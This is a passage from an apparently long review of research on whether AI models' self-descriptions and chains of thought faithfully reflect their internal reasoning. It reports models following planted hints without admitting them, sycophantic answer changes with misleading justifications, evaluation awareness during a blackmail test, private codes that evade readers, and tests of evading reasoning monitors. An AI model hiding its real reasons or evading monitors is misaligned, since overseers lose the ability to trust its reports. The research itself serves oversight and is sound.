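The squared error does not depend on whether a person could read the description, and the reconstructor can learn any code the verbaliser uses. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues left out the warm start in early experiments, some verbalisers began to write garbled text even as their scores rose. The descriptions stay in English because the warm start trains the verbaliser to write that way and the training objective penalises it for drifting far from that style.

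Readable descriptions can also be false without any loss in the score. Imagine that a verbaliser writes "mouse" wherever it would have written "rabbit", and "rabbit" wherever it would have written "mouse", while the reconstructor swaps the words back before it starts. Every reconstruction is the same as before, but a person who reads the text learns the wrong animal. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves this for any one-to-one exchange of texts. Let V be the verbaliser, R the reconstructor, h an activation and σ the exchange. Then

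R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

The exchange and its reversal cancel out, so even a perfect reconstruction score cannot guarantee that a reader will learn anything true. Denamganaï allows that better reconstruction might still accompany truer descriptions in the autoencoders that training actually produces.

Denamganaï reports an experiment by Zhang and Turner which suggests that an autoencoder's descriptions can score well without being plausible. Zhang and Turner started one autoencoder from implausible descriptions instead of the usual summaries. It scored 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a standard autoencoder, but judges found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard one. Training had hardly corrected the bad start. Even 7.6% is low, which makes the quality of the starting descriptions a serious concern.

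*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested individual claims in descriptions from a published autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Replacing a claim with a false alternative made the reconstruction noticeably worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, because the reconstructor is not very sensitive. In a related check, it responded to a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing a whole description did little harm to the reconstruction score, but hiding its content words ruined it. The reconstructor apparently relied on the general subject of the text and ignored most of the details.

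Dingeto also built small artificial scenarios in which the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard training runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the wording was false but the reconstructor relied on it. A second reconstructor, trained separately, could make little use of that wording. It is unclear how far this applies to large models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions of Claude's activations, shuffled them and translated them into French, and the scores fell only slightly. A hidden code would probably not have survived these changes.

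### How often the descriptions are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured false claims by running the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the claims that each description made about the text and judged whether the text supported them. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description correctly gave the subject but also mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle that the passage did not name. This pattern was typical, with claims about themes right more often than claims about names or quotations. Most false claims had some connection to the text.

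The researchers found that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring positions in the text, and that deleting true claims increased the reconstruction error more. The difference in error was too noisy to settle individual cases. The researchers therefore advise reading the descriptions for recurring themes and not relying on single statements.

False claims remained about as frequent throughout training, while the reconstruction score roughly doubled. If better reconstruction required more accurate statements, false claims should have become less frequent. The descriptions did become more informative in other ways, such as revealing a user's occupation when the context implied it, so descriptions can apparently gain useful content without making fewer false claims.

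All of these checks concern the input text, which anyone can compare with the description. The researchers warn that the results don't carry over to claims about what the model is thinking or planning, and those are the claims people most want such a tool for.

### Testing a description by editing it

One way to test a claim about planning is to change the claim and see whether the target model's behaviour changes too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". Opus normally ended the second line with "rabbit". Descriptions of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, as if it had chosen the rhyme in advance.

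The researchers rewrote the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations. They then took the difference between the two, rescaled it and added it to Opus's own activation at the end of the first line:

new activation = original activation + rescaled (edited reconstruction − unedited reconstruction)

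This worked about half the time, producing endings such as "a ferocious mouse". Other completions were odd, including "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the activation outright with the edited reconstruction, Opus's behaviour didn't change. They suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, or that the reconstruction may have been too inaccurate.

Adding a "mouse" signal might make the word "mouse" more likely whether or not the model had a plan. A second experiment is less open to this objection. The researchers told Opus in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward, and then a user asked for a random odd number. Opus almost always gave an even one. When the researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers brought a penalty, without naming any odd number, odd answers became much more common. However, small changes to the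 prompt altered the behaviour, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

Another case led to evidence outside the model. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one conversation that ended in a Russian reply, the descriptions referred to Russian even before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In all five such conversations they examined, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the model switched to it and seldom mentioned other foreign languages.

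The descriptions made the researchers suspect the training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the user's message into English but left the response in its original language. A model trained on such pairs could learn to guess an English writer's "real" language and answer in it. Faulty data did not appear in the descriptions, so the discovery does not confirm everything in them, but they led the researchers to a problem that could be verified without the autoencoder.

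### Identifying a state and explaining what it does

Šekrst and Geld's main objection, published in October 2026, is that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation without correctly explaining what the activation does. In their hypothetical example, the first part of a description says that a state is active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second part says that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be all the reconstructor needs. If so, deleting the second part would not affect the score. Replacing it with a false account, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would affect the score only if the new words changed the reconstruction.

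They compare this to a police line-up, where a witness may describe a suspect well enough for officers to pick him out without knowing what he did that night. The intervention on Dallas and Texas, by contrast, tested a prediction about what the model would do. A good reconstruction can support the identifying part of a description, but it is not evidence of mechanistic faithfulness.

Šekrst and Geld accept that editing words can change a reconstruction, as "mouse" did. They reply that a word raises the reconstruction score if it moves the result closer to the activation, whether or not the word is true. The support for the claim about planning came from the change in Opus's behaviour. They also suggest a weaker reading of the experiment with rewards, in which the edit may have acted like an extra instruction that even numbers bring a penalty. The experiment would then show that the state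 affects the choice, but not that the state is a belief.

The researchers who developed the method do not treat reconstruction as proof, and they defend the method partly by pointing out that other methods confirmed their findings. For example, when Opus ignored the result of a rigged calculator and reported the correct sum, the descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this. Šekrst and Geld agree that such checks are sound, but object that they are least available for hidden goals and deliberate deception, the problems the tool is supposed to detect.

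The dispute is clearest for *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In one safety test, Opus learned that an engineer who planned to replace it was having an affair, so it had a chance to blackmail the engineer. Opus declined, and its written reasoning did not mention a test, but a description of an activation included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". According to Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions showed such awareness on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

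Nobody can directly observe whether Opus believed it was in a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect such a belief. The descriptions showed signs of test awareness more often when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards a pattern associated with testing, and less often when they pushed the other way. Rewriting test questions to sound like real requests also tended to reduce these signs. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing "this prompt looks artificial" or "this is in benchmark format" would respond in the same way. Their objection seems right. The results show that Opus represents something that separates tests from ordinary use, but they do not establish that the description names it correctly.

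Šekrst and Geld propose reporting the two parts of a description separately and labelling the account of what a state does as a hypothesis until it passes an intervention test. Researchers could edit only that account, then reconstruct the activation from both the original and edited descriptions. If the two reconstructions were the same, the reconstruction score would not be evidence for the claim. If they differed, researchers could add the difference to the model's activation, as in the rabbit experiment, and see whether the model behaved as the claim predicts.

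Denamganaï used small open models to measure the gap between identifying a conversation and describing it accurately. For each of 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and 93 with Gemma-3-12B, a language model wrote one true account and eight false ones that differed from it in one or two details. Another language model then tried to pick out the true account using only the autoencoder's description. On a scale from 0% (its score with an unrelated description) to 100% (a perfect score), it scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. When given the conversation itself, it scored between 92% and 100%. Telling which conversation an account came from was much easier, with scores of 58% to 74% for Qwen.

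Denamganaï also tested whether the descriptions would reveal that a hint had caused a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which the conversation alone could not show. Denamganaï reran the models without the hints to find out when this had happened. A simple probe could detect it from the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. Larger autoencoders may do better, but this is direct evidence against assuming that a description covers everything that matters in an activation.

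### Whose knowledge a description contains

A model that describes another model's activations can add information from its own training. For example, a target model processes "Alice lives in Paris", and a second model, given the resulting activation, generates the description "Alice lives in France". The activation may have contained "France", or it may have contained only "Paris" and the describing model added the country.

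*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested two older methods for this problem. *Patchscopes* inserts an activation into a prompt and lets an ordinary language model continue the text. *LIT* first trains the describing model to answer questions about activations. On a standard set of questions, such as the currency of a country, LIT was right 64% of the time with the model Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1 was also right 64% of the time when it saw only the original text. Good results on these questions therefore do not show that a method reads anything beyond the input.

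Li and colleagues then trained target models on facts about invented people. When the facts fitted what someone might guess from the names, LIT gave the right country for 72% of the people. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, this fell to 3%. The describing model's answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones the target model had learned. When the countries, foods and games were also invented, both methods scored zero on every question.

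They also reversed the experiment by teaching the invented facts to the describing model and not to the target. If the answers had come from the activations, the score should have been zero. LIT scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some successes were probably guesses. But even a lucky guess had to use an invented name that only the describing model had learned.

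*Activation oracles* are a more general successor to LIT. A researcher gives the oracle an activation and can ask any question about it, such as whether it encodes the information that the model is being tested. Developers train oracles to answer questions with known answers, such as what instructions the target model received, and to predict the text around an activation. In early tests, oracles extracted secret words from models trained to hide them.

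They did much worse on three harder tasks in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), scoring at or near chance on all of them:

- Before a model had answered an arithmetic problem, the oracle had to predict its answer. It gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was.
- A model changed its answer to suit a user, then wrote reasoning that justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle could not reliably distinguish this from honest reasoning.
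- A model received a logic puzzle with a key fact missing. The oracle could not say what the model was confused about.

The researchers chose these tasks because repeating nearby text would not help. They attribute many of the oracles' apparent successes on other tasks to such repetition, and others to the oracle's own knowledge, which dominated its answers about topics that Chinese models censor. The oracles showed some skill in settings closer to their training, such as detecting a slight disturbance to a model's activations before it affected the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) later improved the training and made oracles more convenient to use, but it describes the gains in capability as marginal.

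Results for one method do not automatically apply to another. Li and colleagues did not test natural language autoencoders, and Šekrst and Geld's argument is about reconstruction, which oracles do not use. The table shows how each objection applies.

| Objection | Natural language autoencoders | Activation oracles | Patchscopes and LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good reconstruction does not make the text true | Applies directly | Does not apply, since no one reconstructs the activation | Does not apply, for the same reason |
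| The text may only repeat the input | Applies in part, since descriptions sometimes quote the input | Explains many apparent successes | Could explain the results on standard questions |
| The describing model may use its own knowledge | Possible, but not tested by Li and colleagues | Seen with censored topics | Shown with invented people |
| The question may suggest the answer | Does not apply, since there is no specific question | Applies | Applies when a prompt asks for a particular fact |

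The last row is an advantage for autoencoders. Someone who asks an oracle whether a model thinks its user is Russian has already suggested the answer. An autoencoder's description that mentions Russian is better evidence because no question suggested it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that rewording a question could shift the scores of their own oracles by 10%.

There is also some evidence that autoencoders can convey information that the describing model did not have. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models that were further trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the retrained model and had a verbaliser describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models.

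### What reconstruction and success in audits establish

The developers also defend the descriptions as a help to people investigating models. They tested this on the model from the previous section that had learned to exploit flaws in a reward model, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. An AI agent questioned the model, examined its activations and tried to identify the motive behind its odd habits. Anthropic reports that agents with an autoencoder succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the model's training data. Agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

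Most investigations still failed, and the autoencoder did not significantly increase the number of odd habits agents found. The researchers had also revised the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which may have favoured the new tool. But a rise from under 3% to at least 12% is substantial for a problem that other tools had barely helped with.

The result does not establish whether the information came from the activation. The verbaliser began as a copy of the model under investigation, which had learned about the flaws from invented documents that discussed a fictional research paper. Its descriptions could have come from that training instead, as the describing models' did in the experiments with invented people. The activation probably made some difference, because descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a later layer included some of the habits but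 not reward models. The distinction may not matter much to an investigator, since either source reveals something the model had learned, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what the model was representing when it gave a particular answer.

An investigator can also tolerate many false descriptions, because each one is only a lead. If one description in ten pointed to the real motive and the investigator could test all ten by questioning the model, the tool would be useful even though nine were wrong. Success in an audit therefore shows that the descriptions, taken together, contain helpful leads. A high reconstruction score shows that the text contains enough information for one particular reconstructor to recover much of an activation. Neither result justifies acting on a single description of why a model did something.

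## Experiments on models' own stated reasoning

The tools in the previous section require access to a model's activations, which few people have. A chain of thought is text that people can read without that access, although some companies show users only a summary. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that a summary may leave out hesitation and self-correction and so make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

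Even the complete text may not describe what produced the answer. Developers mostly reward a model for right answers or responses that people like, and neither reward requires the text to describe the network's computation. A model can also imitate the human explanations in its training data, as Haiku apparently did when it described adding 36 and 59.

But the text can also be part of the computation. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of work before it writes the next piece of text. Once it writes down an intermediate result, every later step can use it. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 by writing 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then 408. If it gets the total by reading the two products from its own text, changing 68 to 78 should change the answer to 418. If it had found 408 before it wrote anything, the change might make no difference. Dhoot,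 Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, call the first case "CoT-as-computation" and the second "CoT-as-rationalization", using names from a 2025 paper. Even when the text is part of the computation, it is incomplete, since it doesn't show how the network arrived at 340.

### Planting a hint

The best-known test is to change a prompt in a way that should not affect the answer, then check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the change. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues showed models a few worked multiple-choice questions whose right answer was always (A), followed by a new question. The models became more likely to choose (A) even when it was wrong, and their written reasoning gave other grounds for the choice without mentioning the pattern.

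In a more recent example from Li, Ma and colleagues, a model correctly answered that a speech by Pope Urban II about Jerusalem concerned pilgrimages. When the researchers added that a Stanford professor favoured the option about rebuilding trade routes, the model switched to that option. If adding a hint changes the answer, researchers know that the hint influenced it without having to understand the network.

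The usual score counts only the cases in which the hint worked. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, starts with questions that the model answers correctly and plants a wrong answer in each. Then

acknowledgement rate = switches to the planted answer that the reasoning attributes to the hint ÷ all switches to the planted answer

Chen and colleagues reported such rates for two models trained to reason at length in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases in which it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, averaged over six kinds of hint. In most of these cases, reading the reasoning would not have revealed that a hint had changed the answer.

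Dhoot and colleagues tested eleven newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on graduate-level science questions. Each model got 60 questions that it had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. The hint was a wrong answer in a block of labels attached to the question. Models sometimes pick a wrong option by chance, so the researchers subtracted how often that happened:

score = share of answers that follow the hint without acknowledging it − share that choose the same option when there is no hint

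All eleven scores were above zero, ranging from 0.03 for two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b, to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. With 60 questions, 0.03 is about two answers, so the true scores of those two models may be zero, while 0.38 is about 23 answers. A low score can mean that a model ignores hints or that it admits using them, and models that did one did not necessarily do the other. Gemini 3 Flash followed hints most often but was average at acknowledging them, while GPT-5.5 followed them only moderately often but acknowledged them least.

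The researchers also tested an open model, OLMo 3, after successive stages of its training, using 100 questions and 20 attempts at each.

| Training stage just completed | Answers that followed the hint | Share of these that did not acknowledge it, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example responses | 19% | 43% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse responses | 15% | 57% |
| Rewards for answers that can be checked | 10% | 51% |

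After the first stage, the model often worked out the right answer, acknowledged that the hint conflicted with it, and openly switched to the hinted answer. One response ended, "I'll go with B, but I'm not sure why". After the second stage, it followed hints less often, but when it did, it tended to rework its argument until it reached the hinted answer, then presented that answer as its own conclusion. These later explanations read better but are less informative. The small drop in the last row is not statistically significant, and other models may develop differently.

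These rates also depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. In 76% of the unacknowledged cases after the final stage, the reasoning still mentioned the planted labels. For instance, it might discuss a label giving the question's success rate without attributing the answer to the hint. A more lenient judge would have rated the model much more faithful.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that hint tests will become less informative because better models are harder to sway, which leaves few cases to examine. The results for GPT-5.5 show that this had not yet happened for every leading model.

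### Cutting and changing the steps

A hint test checks whether the reasoning leaves out a known influence, but not whether the answer depends on the reasoning that is there. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this dependence in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by altering the reasoning text of a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

In one question, 30% of the people in an imaginary country own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model had to choose the percentage of all the people who own at least four. It multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and correctly chose 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning and let it continue. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer. The question still gave 24%, so the model must have been relying on its own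 altered text.

The researchers also cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer straight away. The table gives results for four of the eight sets. The last two columns show how often the answer changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers altered the reasoning.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Answer differs after a cut | Answer differs after a mistake |
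|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| Logic problems (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The model nearly always gave the same answers to easy science questions, regardless of changes to its stated reasoning. Its answers to algebra problems depended heavily on that reasoning. The reasoning also affected its answers to logic problems but barely improved them, so a model can depend on its reasoning without benefiting much from it.

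Two further experiments ruled out less obvious explanations for why written reasoning improves accuracy. Rows of dots in place of the reasoning did not raise accuracy, so the benefit does not come only from the extra computation that longer text allows. Accuracy stayed about the same when another model paraphrased the reasoning, so the benefit does not depend on information hidden in the exact wording. Both results come from a 2023 model, and developers have since trained models to make much heavier use of written reasoning.

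On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of one with 175 billion. This surprised many readers, who assumed that better models are better in every way. On addition problems, too, larger models depended less on their written steps, and models of every size depended less on them for easier sums. Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters gained little or no accuracy from reasoning, perhaps because they could not yet use it.

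Lanham and colleagues describe this as larger models producing less faithful reasoning, but they measured only how much a model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes. A model that can find the answer without writing anything doesn't need the text, but the text may still be accurate, just as a person who knows the answer to a sum immediately can correctly explain how to work it out. The researchers note that reasoning written after the conclusion is settled can be faithful. Such reasoning can go wrong more easily, though, because an error in it need not affect the answer.

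Results also depend on how the reasoning is altered. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that removing the last part of the reasoning usually did less damage than putting a wrong value there, which models often copied. Copying shows that the planted value can affect the answer, but not that the model needed the original value, since a model may be able to work out a missing value and still copy one it is given.

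### Problems that require written steps

If models depend on their text mainly when a problem is too hard to solve without it, a hint that is hard to decode should show up in that text. Dhoot and colleagues tested this by replacing the plain hint with a small calculation, such as "(X + D) mod 4", where A counts as 0, B as 1 and so on. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26. Dividing 26 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, so the hint points to option C.

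Most models now hardly ever followed the hint without showing the calculation. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed it often, but almost always wrote out the decoding. The clearest exception was Qwen3.5-122B, with a score of 0.17, though it had received a different type of puzzle. The result suggests that reasoning is harder to leave out when a model needs to write it down to reach the answer. However, a model may ignore a complicated hint either because it cannot decode it without writing out the steps or because it is not inclined to follow it, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

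To find out when models need written steps, the researchers compared how accurately each model decoded a puzzle with and without them. For remainders of large products, such as (381 × 350) mod 4, writing changed accuracy by at most 12 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 but by 44 to 56 points for GPT-5.5. The same written calculation could therefore be necessary for one model's answer but not for another's. This problem also has a shortcut. Dividing 381 by 4 leaves a remainder of 1 and dividing 350 by 4 leaves 2, so the product leaves 1 × 2 = 2. A model that used the shortcut internally could still write out the full multiplication, and its text would then reach the right answer by a method the model had not used.

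Models usually wrote out the decoding even when they didn't need to. On each type of puzzle, every model followed the hint without mentioning it at most 30% of the time. Models therefore show their work partly because they need to, but probably also because of habits learned in training.

### Which steps matter

A long chain of thought may contain hundreds of steps, and a reader wants to know which ones led to the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* measures this by stopping a response before and after each step and letting the model continue 50 times from each point. The *advantage* of a step is

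advantage = share of continuations that reach the original answer after the step − share that reach it before the step

While solving a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have set the problem up wrong, and later that it might have misplaced point A. Both sentences look like routine checking. The first did not change the chance of reaching the final answer, but the second led the model to find a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

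In the experiment, small Qwen3 models each answered 180 mathematics questions ten times. A step counted as consequential if it very probably changed the chance of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. In the main comparison, fewer than 2% of steps qualified. The researchers then asked other language models to pick out these steps from the text. Without special training, the best of them scored only about a ninth of the highest score that the noise in the measurements allowed.

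Training helped judges identify consequential steps, but mostly in responses that ended in a wrong answer. Trained judges selected the 0.5% of steps they considered most important. In responses with a wrong answer, 55% to 60% of the selected steps were consequential, close to the achievable maximum of about 61%. In responses with a right answer, only 8% to 16% were, against a maximum of 72%. Some of the consequential steps in the wrong-answer responses may have been easy to identify, because the consequential step was often the one that announced the answer. The judges were language models, so the result does not directly measure what people can see, but the judges had training that ordinary readers do not get.

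Advantage differs from causal importance, however. When multiplying 17 by 24, a competent model will write "17 × 4 = 68" nearly every time it reaches that point. Writing the step therefore hardly changes the chance of ending at 408, so its advantage is close to zero, even though the answer may depend on it completely. The paper acknowledges this and treats advantage as a measure of how much a step adds to the model's chance of reaching the correct answer. The judges' poor results are then less surprising, because advantage depends on what else the model might have written, which the text doesn't show.

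The same caution applies to the paper's finding that, with a long reasoning mode on, the model was likely to reach the right answer from the first step in 61% of responses, compared with 24% with the mode off. The paper concludes that, with the mode on, the model had effectively solved more problems before the response began. But every continuation contained its own reasoning, so the model may have been able to solve the problem reliably in writing without having solved it in advance.

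Measuring advantage can also add detail to a hint test. In one test, a model judged 100 personal anecdotes in which most readers had thought the writer was in the wrong. A hint that the writer was not in the wrong raised the model's agreement with that view from 37% to 95%. The share of responses with at least one consequential step, meaning a step that noticeably changed where the reasoning was heading, fell from 58% to 15%.

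### Predicting answers to related questions

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* starts from what a user might want an explanation for, which is to know how the model will behave in similar cases. A model receives, for example, a description of a patient, says whether the patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model then predicts the first model's answer for a real patient who differs in one or two details. It makes one prediction without seeing the explanation and one after seeing it. The improvement is

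normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, so the gain is 30%.

The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions about health, income, employment and moral dilemmas, with five other models making the predictions. Every model's explanations improved the predictions, with gains of 11% to 37%. The study reached the same conclusion for chains of thought as for explanations written for users. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because models do not always give the same answer twice. For one model, a perfect predictor could have gained only 78%, compared with the 36% gained with its explanations.

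An explanation can be helpful without containing any information about the model that gave it, because an outsider's guess at the reasons might help just as much. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
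| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations were consistently better than other models', so they carry some information that the others lack. But explanations from other models produced about nine-tenths of the gain, so most of the benefit apparently came from a sensible account of why anyone might give that answer.

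The average also includes failures. GPT-5.2 was asked about a car that would kill four men if it continued straight or four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve, contrary to that principle. The gain for moral dilemmas was only 6%, compared with 43% for questions about diabetes.

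### Why some tests find faithful reasoning and others do not

Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess 1,000 loan applications, and the model's reasoning for every refusal cites missed payments. In 950 files, missed payments do decide the outcome. The other 50 contain a note that the branch manager would prefer a refusal, and this note decides the outcome but never appears in the reasoning. The explanations would help someone predict decisions on ordinary files, but a study of only the files with notes would find that no explanation mentions the real cause. A researcher who had only one of these findings could not infer the other from it.

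Published results differ because each test checks a different link between a chain of thought and the answer. The same chain of thought can therefore pass one test and fail the others.

| Test | What a good result establishes | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Planting a hint | The text reports one known influence | It may omit influences that nobody planted |
| Changing a step | The answer depends on the text | The text may misdescribe how the model arrived at the step |
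| Predicting related answers | The text carries information about how the answers vary | The model may use a different procedure that gives similar answers |

The prediction test therefore measures behavioural faithfulness over a range of ordinary questions. Changing a step in the written reasoning comes closer to measuring mechanistic faithfulness, but covers only the part of the mechanism that passes through the text. This difference also explains why model size seems to have opposite effects on the two tests. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models relied less on what they wrote, whereas *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that larger Qwen 3 models wrote explanations that were more useful for predicting their behaviour. A more capable model may well both need its written steps less and describe its criteria more accurately.

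A model's results can also improve without its stated reasoning improving. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, studied a driving model that describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre and then plans a path. They used 200 scenes to compare the model before and after a stage of training that rewarded accurate paths. The paths often improved even where the stated reasoning had stayed the same or become worse. They then trained a model to keep its description, justification and path consistent with one another. They prove, under idealised assumptions, that reasoning must be consistent to be faithful, but it may be consistent and still be a rationalisation of a path chosen in some other way.

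### Usefulness for monitoring

Companies also use chains of thought to watch for errors and misconduct. *Monitorability* is how well a particular monitor, human or machine, can detect a particular behaviour from the model's text and answers. It does not necessarily follow from faithfulness. Li, Ma and colleagues describe one case in which a monitor failed despite some evidence that the reasoning was connected to the answer, and another in which a monitor succeeded without any evidence that the reasoning was faithful.

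In the first experiment, a model analysed computer code for security flaws. The researchers found a pattern in its activations associated with identifying a flaw and removed it. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random patterns. This is at best weak evidence, since the difference was of borderline statistical significance. A jury of three language models then graded the analyses as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, but its grade matched the human grade only 42% of the time, compared with 53% if it had graded every analysis as correct.

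One analysis claimed that hidden null characters would make a program copy more text than it had room for. The jury accepted this, but two human reviewers rejected it, because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character. The jury had all the information it needed to find the mistake. More faithful reasoning would not have helped, because the jury misjudged a technical claim.

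The second case used hints like the one about the Stanford professor. A monitor that also knew the right answers correctly classified all 22 selected cases as swayed or not swayed, but so did a simple rule that looked only at the final answer. About 73% of the chains of thought mentioned the expert, but mentioning an influence does not show that the text describes how it worked. In seven experiments, the researchers copied activations from a run without the hint into a run with it, and none located a compact part of the network responsible for the change in answer. The mechanism may be spread widely across the network, or their methods may have missed it.

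Published measurements on the newest models mostly concern monitoring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, a finding based largely on tests that told the model to avoid detection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published the same month, describes the model's control over its written reasoning as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. Neither finding measures how often stated reasoning is faithful, since a model that can control its text when told to may still report its reasons accurately when it has no cause to misreport them.

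### People's reports of their own reasons

People also misreport why they did things. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected the evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pair on the far right was preferred by 40% of the shoppers, and the pair on the far left by only 12%. Position worked much like the hint in a hint test, but nobody gave it as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

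Nisbett and Wilson also found that observers who knew only the circumstances of an experiment gave much the same reasons as the participants. They concluded that both groups drew on common beliefs about what influences people. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* made a similar check on language models by swapping explanations, and found a similar result, except that the models' own explanations had a small advantage.

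K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the accuracy of people's reports about their own thinking depends on when and what they are asked. People who think aloud while solving a problem can report what they are attending to, even if they are poor at explaining afterwards why they acted. A chain of thought resembles thinking aloud in that it comes before the answer, and the experiments with altered steps confirm that models sometimes use it. But a person thinking aloud reports thoughts that would occur anyway, whereas a language model may carry out some of the steps only in the writing.

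In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues argue that policies that demand a full account of a machine's inner workings apply a double standard, based on too high an opinion of human transparency. We accept everyday reasons from judges and loan officers without asking for an account of their neurons, although we know that such reasons can be incomplete or wrong.

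They are right that no one expects a complete mechanistic account from a person, and that most applicants couldn't use one. But Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued in 2022 that some situations justify asking more of algorithms. One reason is scale. A loan officer swayed by the layout of a form affects one office, but a model with the same weakness may repeat it in every decision a bank makes. People also share enough experience to guess at each other's likely errors, and they have much less to go on when a system learned to explain itself by imitating human explanations. The fact that human reports are unreliable doesn't make a machine's reports more reliable, and it is as good a reason to check people's decisions as it is to leave a machine's unchecked.

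A model's stated reasoning is also easier to check than a person's. Nisbett and Wilson could not ask the same shopper to choose again with the stockings rearranged and no memory of the first choice, so they had to infer the effect of position from a group. Researchers can give a model the same question with and without a hint, or restart its reasoning from the same sentence 50 times. They can therefore show that a particular factor changed a particular model's answers and that the stated reasoning left that factor out.

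A good result is harder to interpret than a bad one. Lanham and colleagues could not independently observe the model's internal process, so they designed each test to rule out one way in which reasoning could be unfaithful, and they could not say whether their list was complete. Even a model that acknowledged every planted hint might be responding to something else in the question that nobody had thought to vary.

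## Evidence from law and from systems in use

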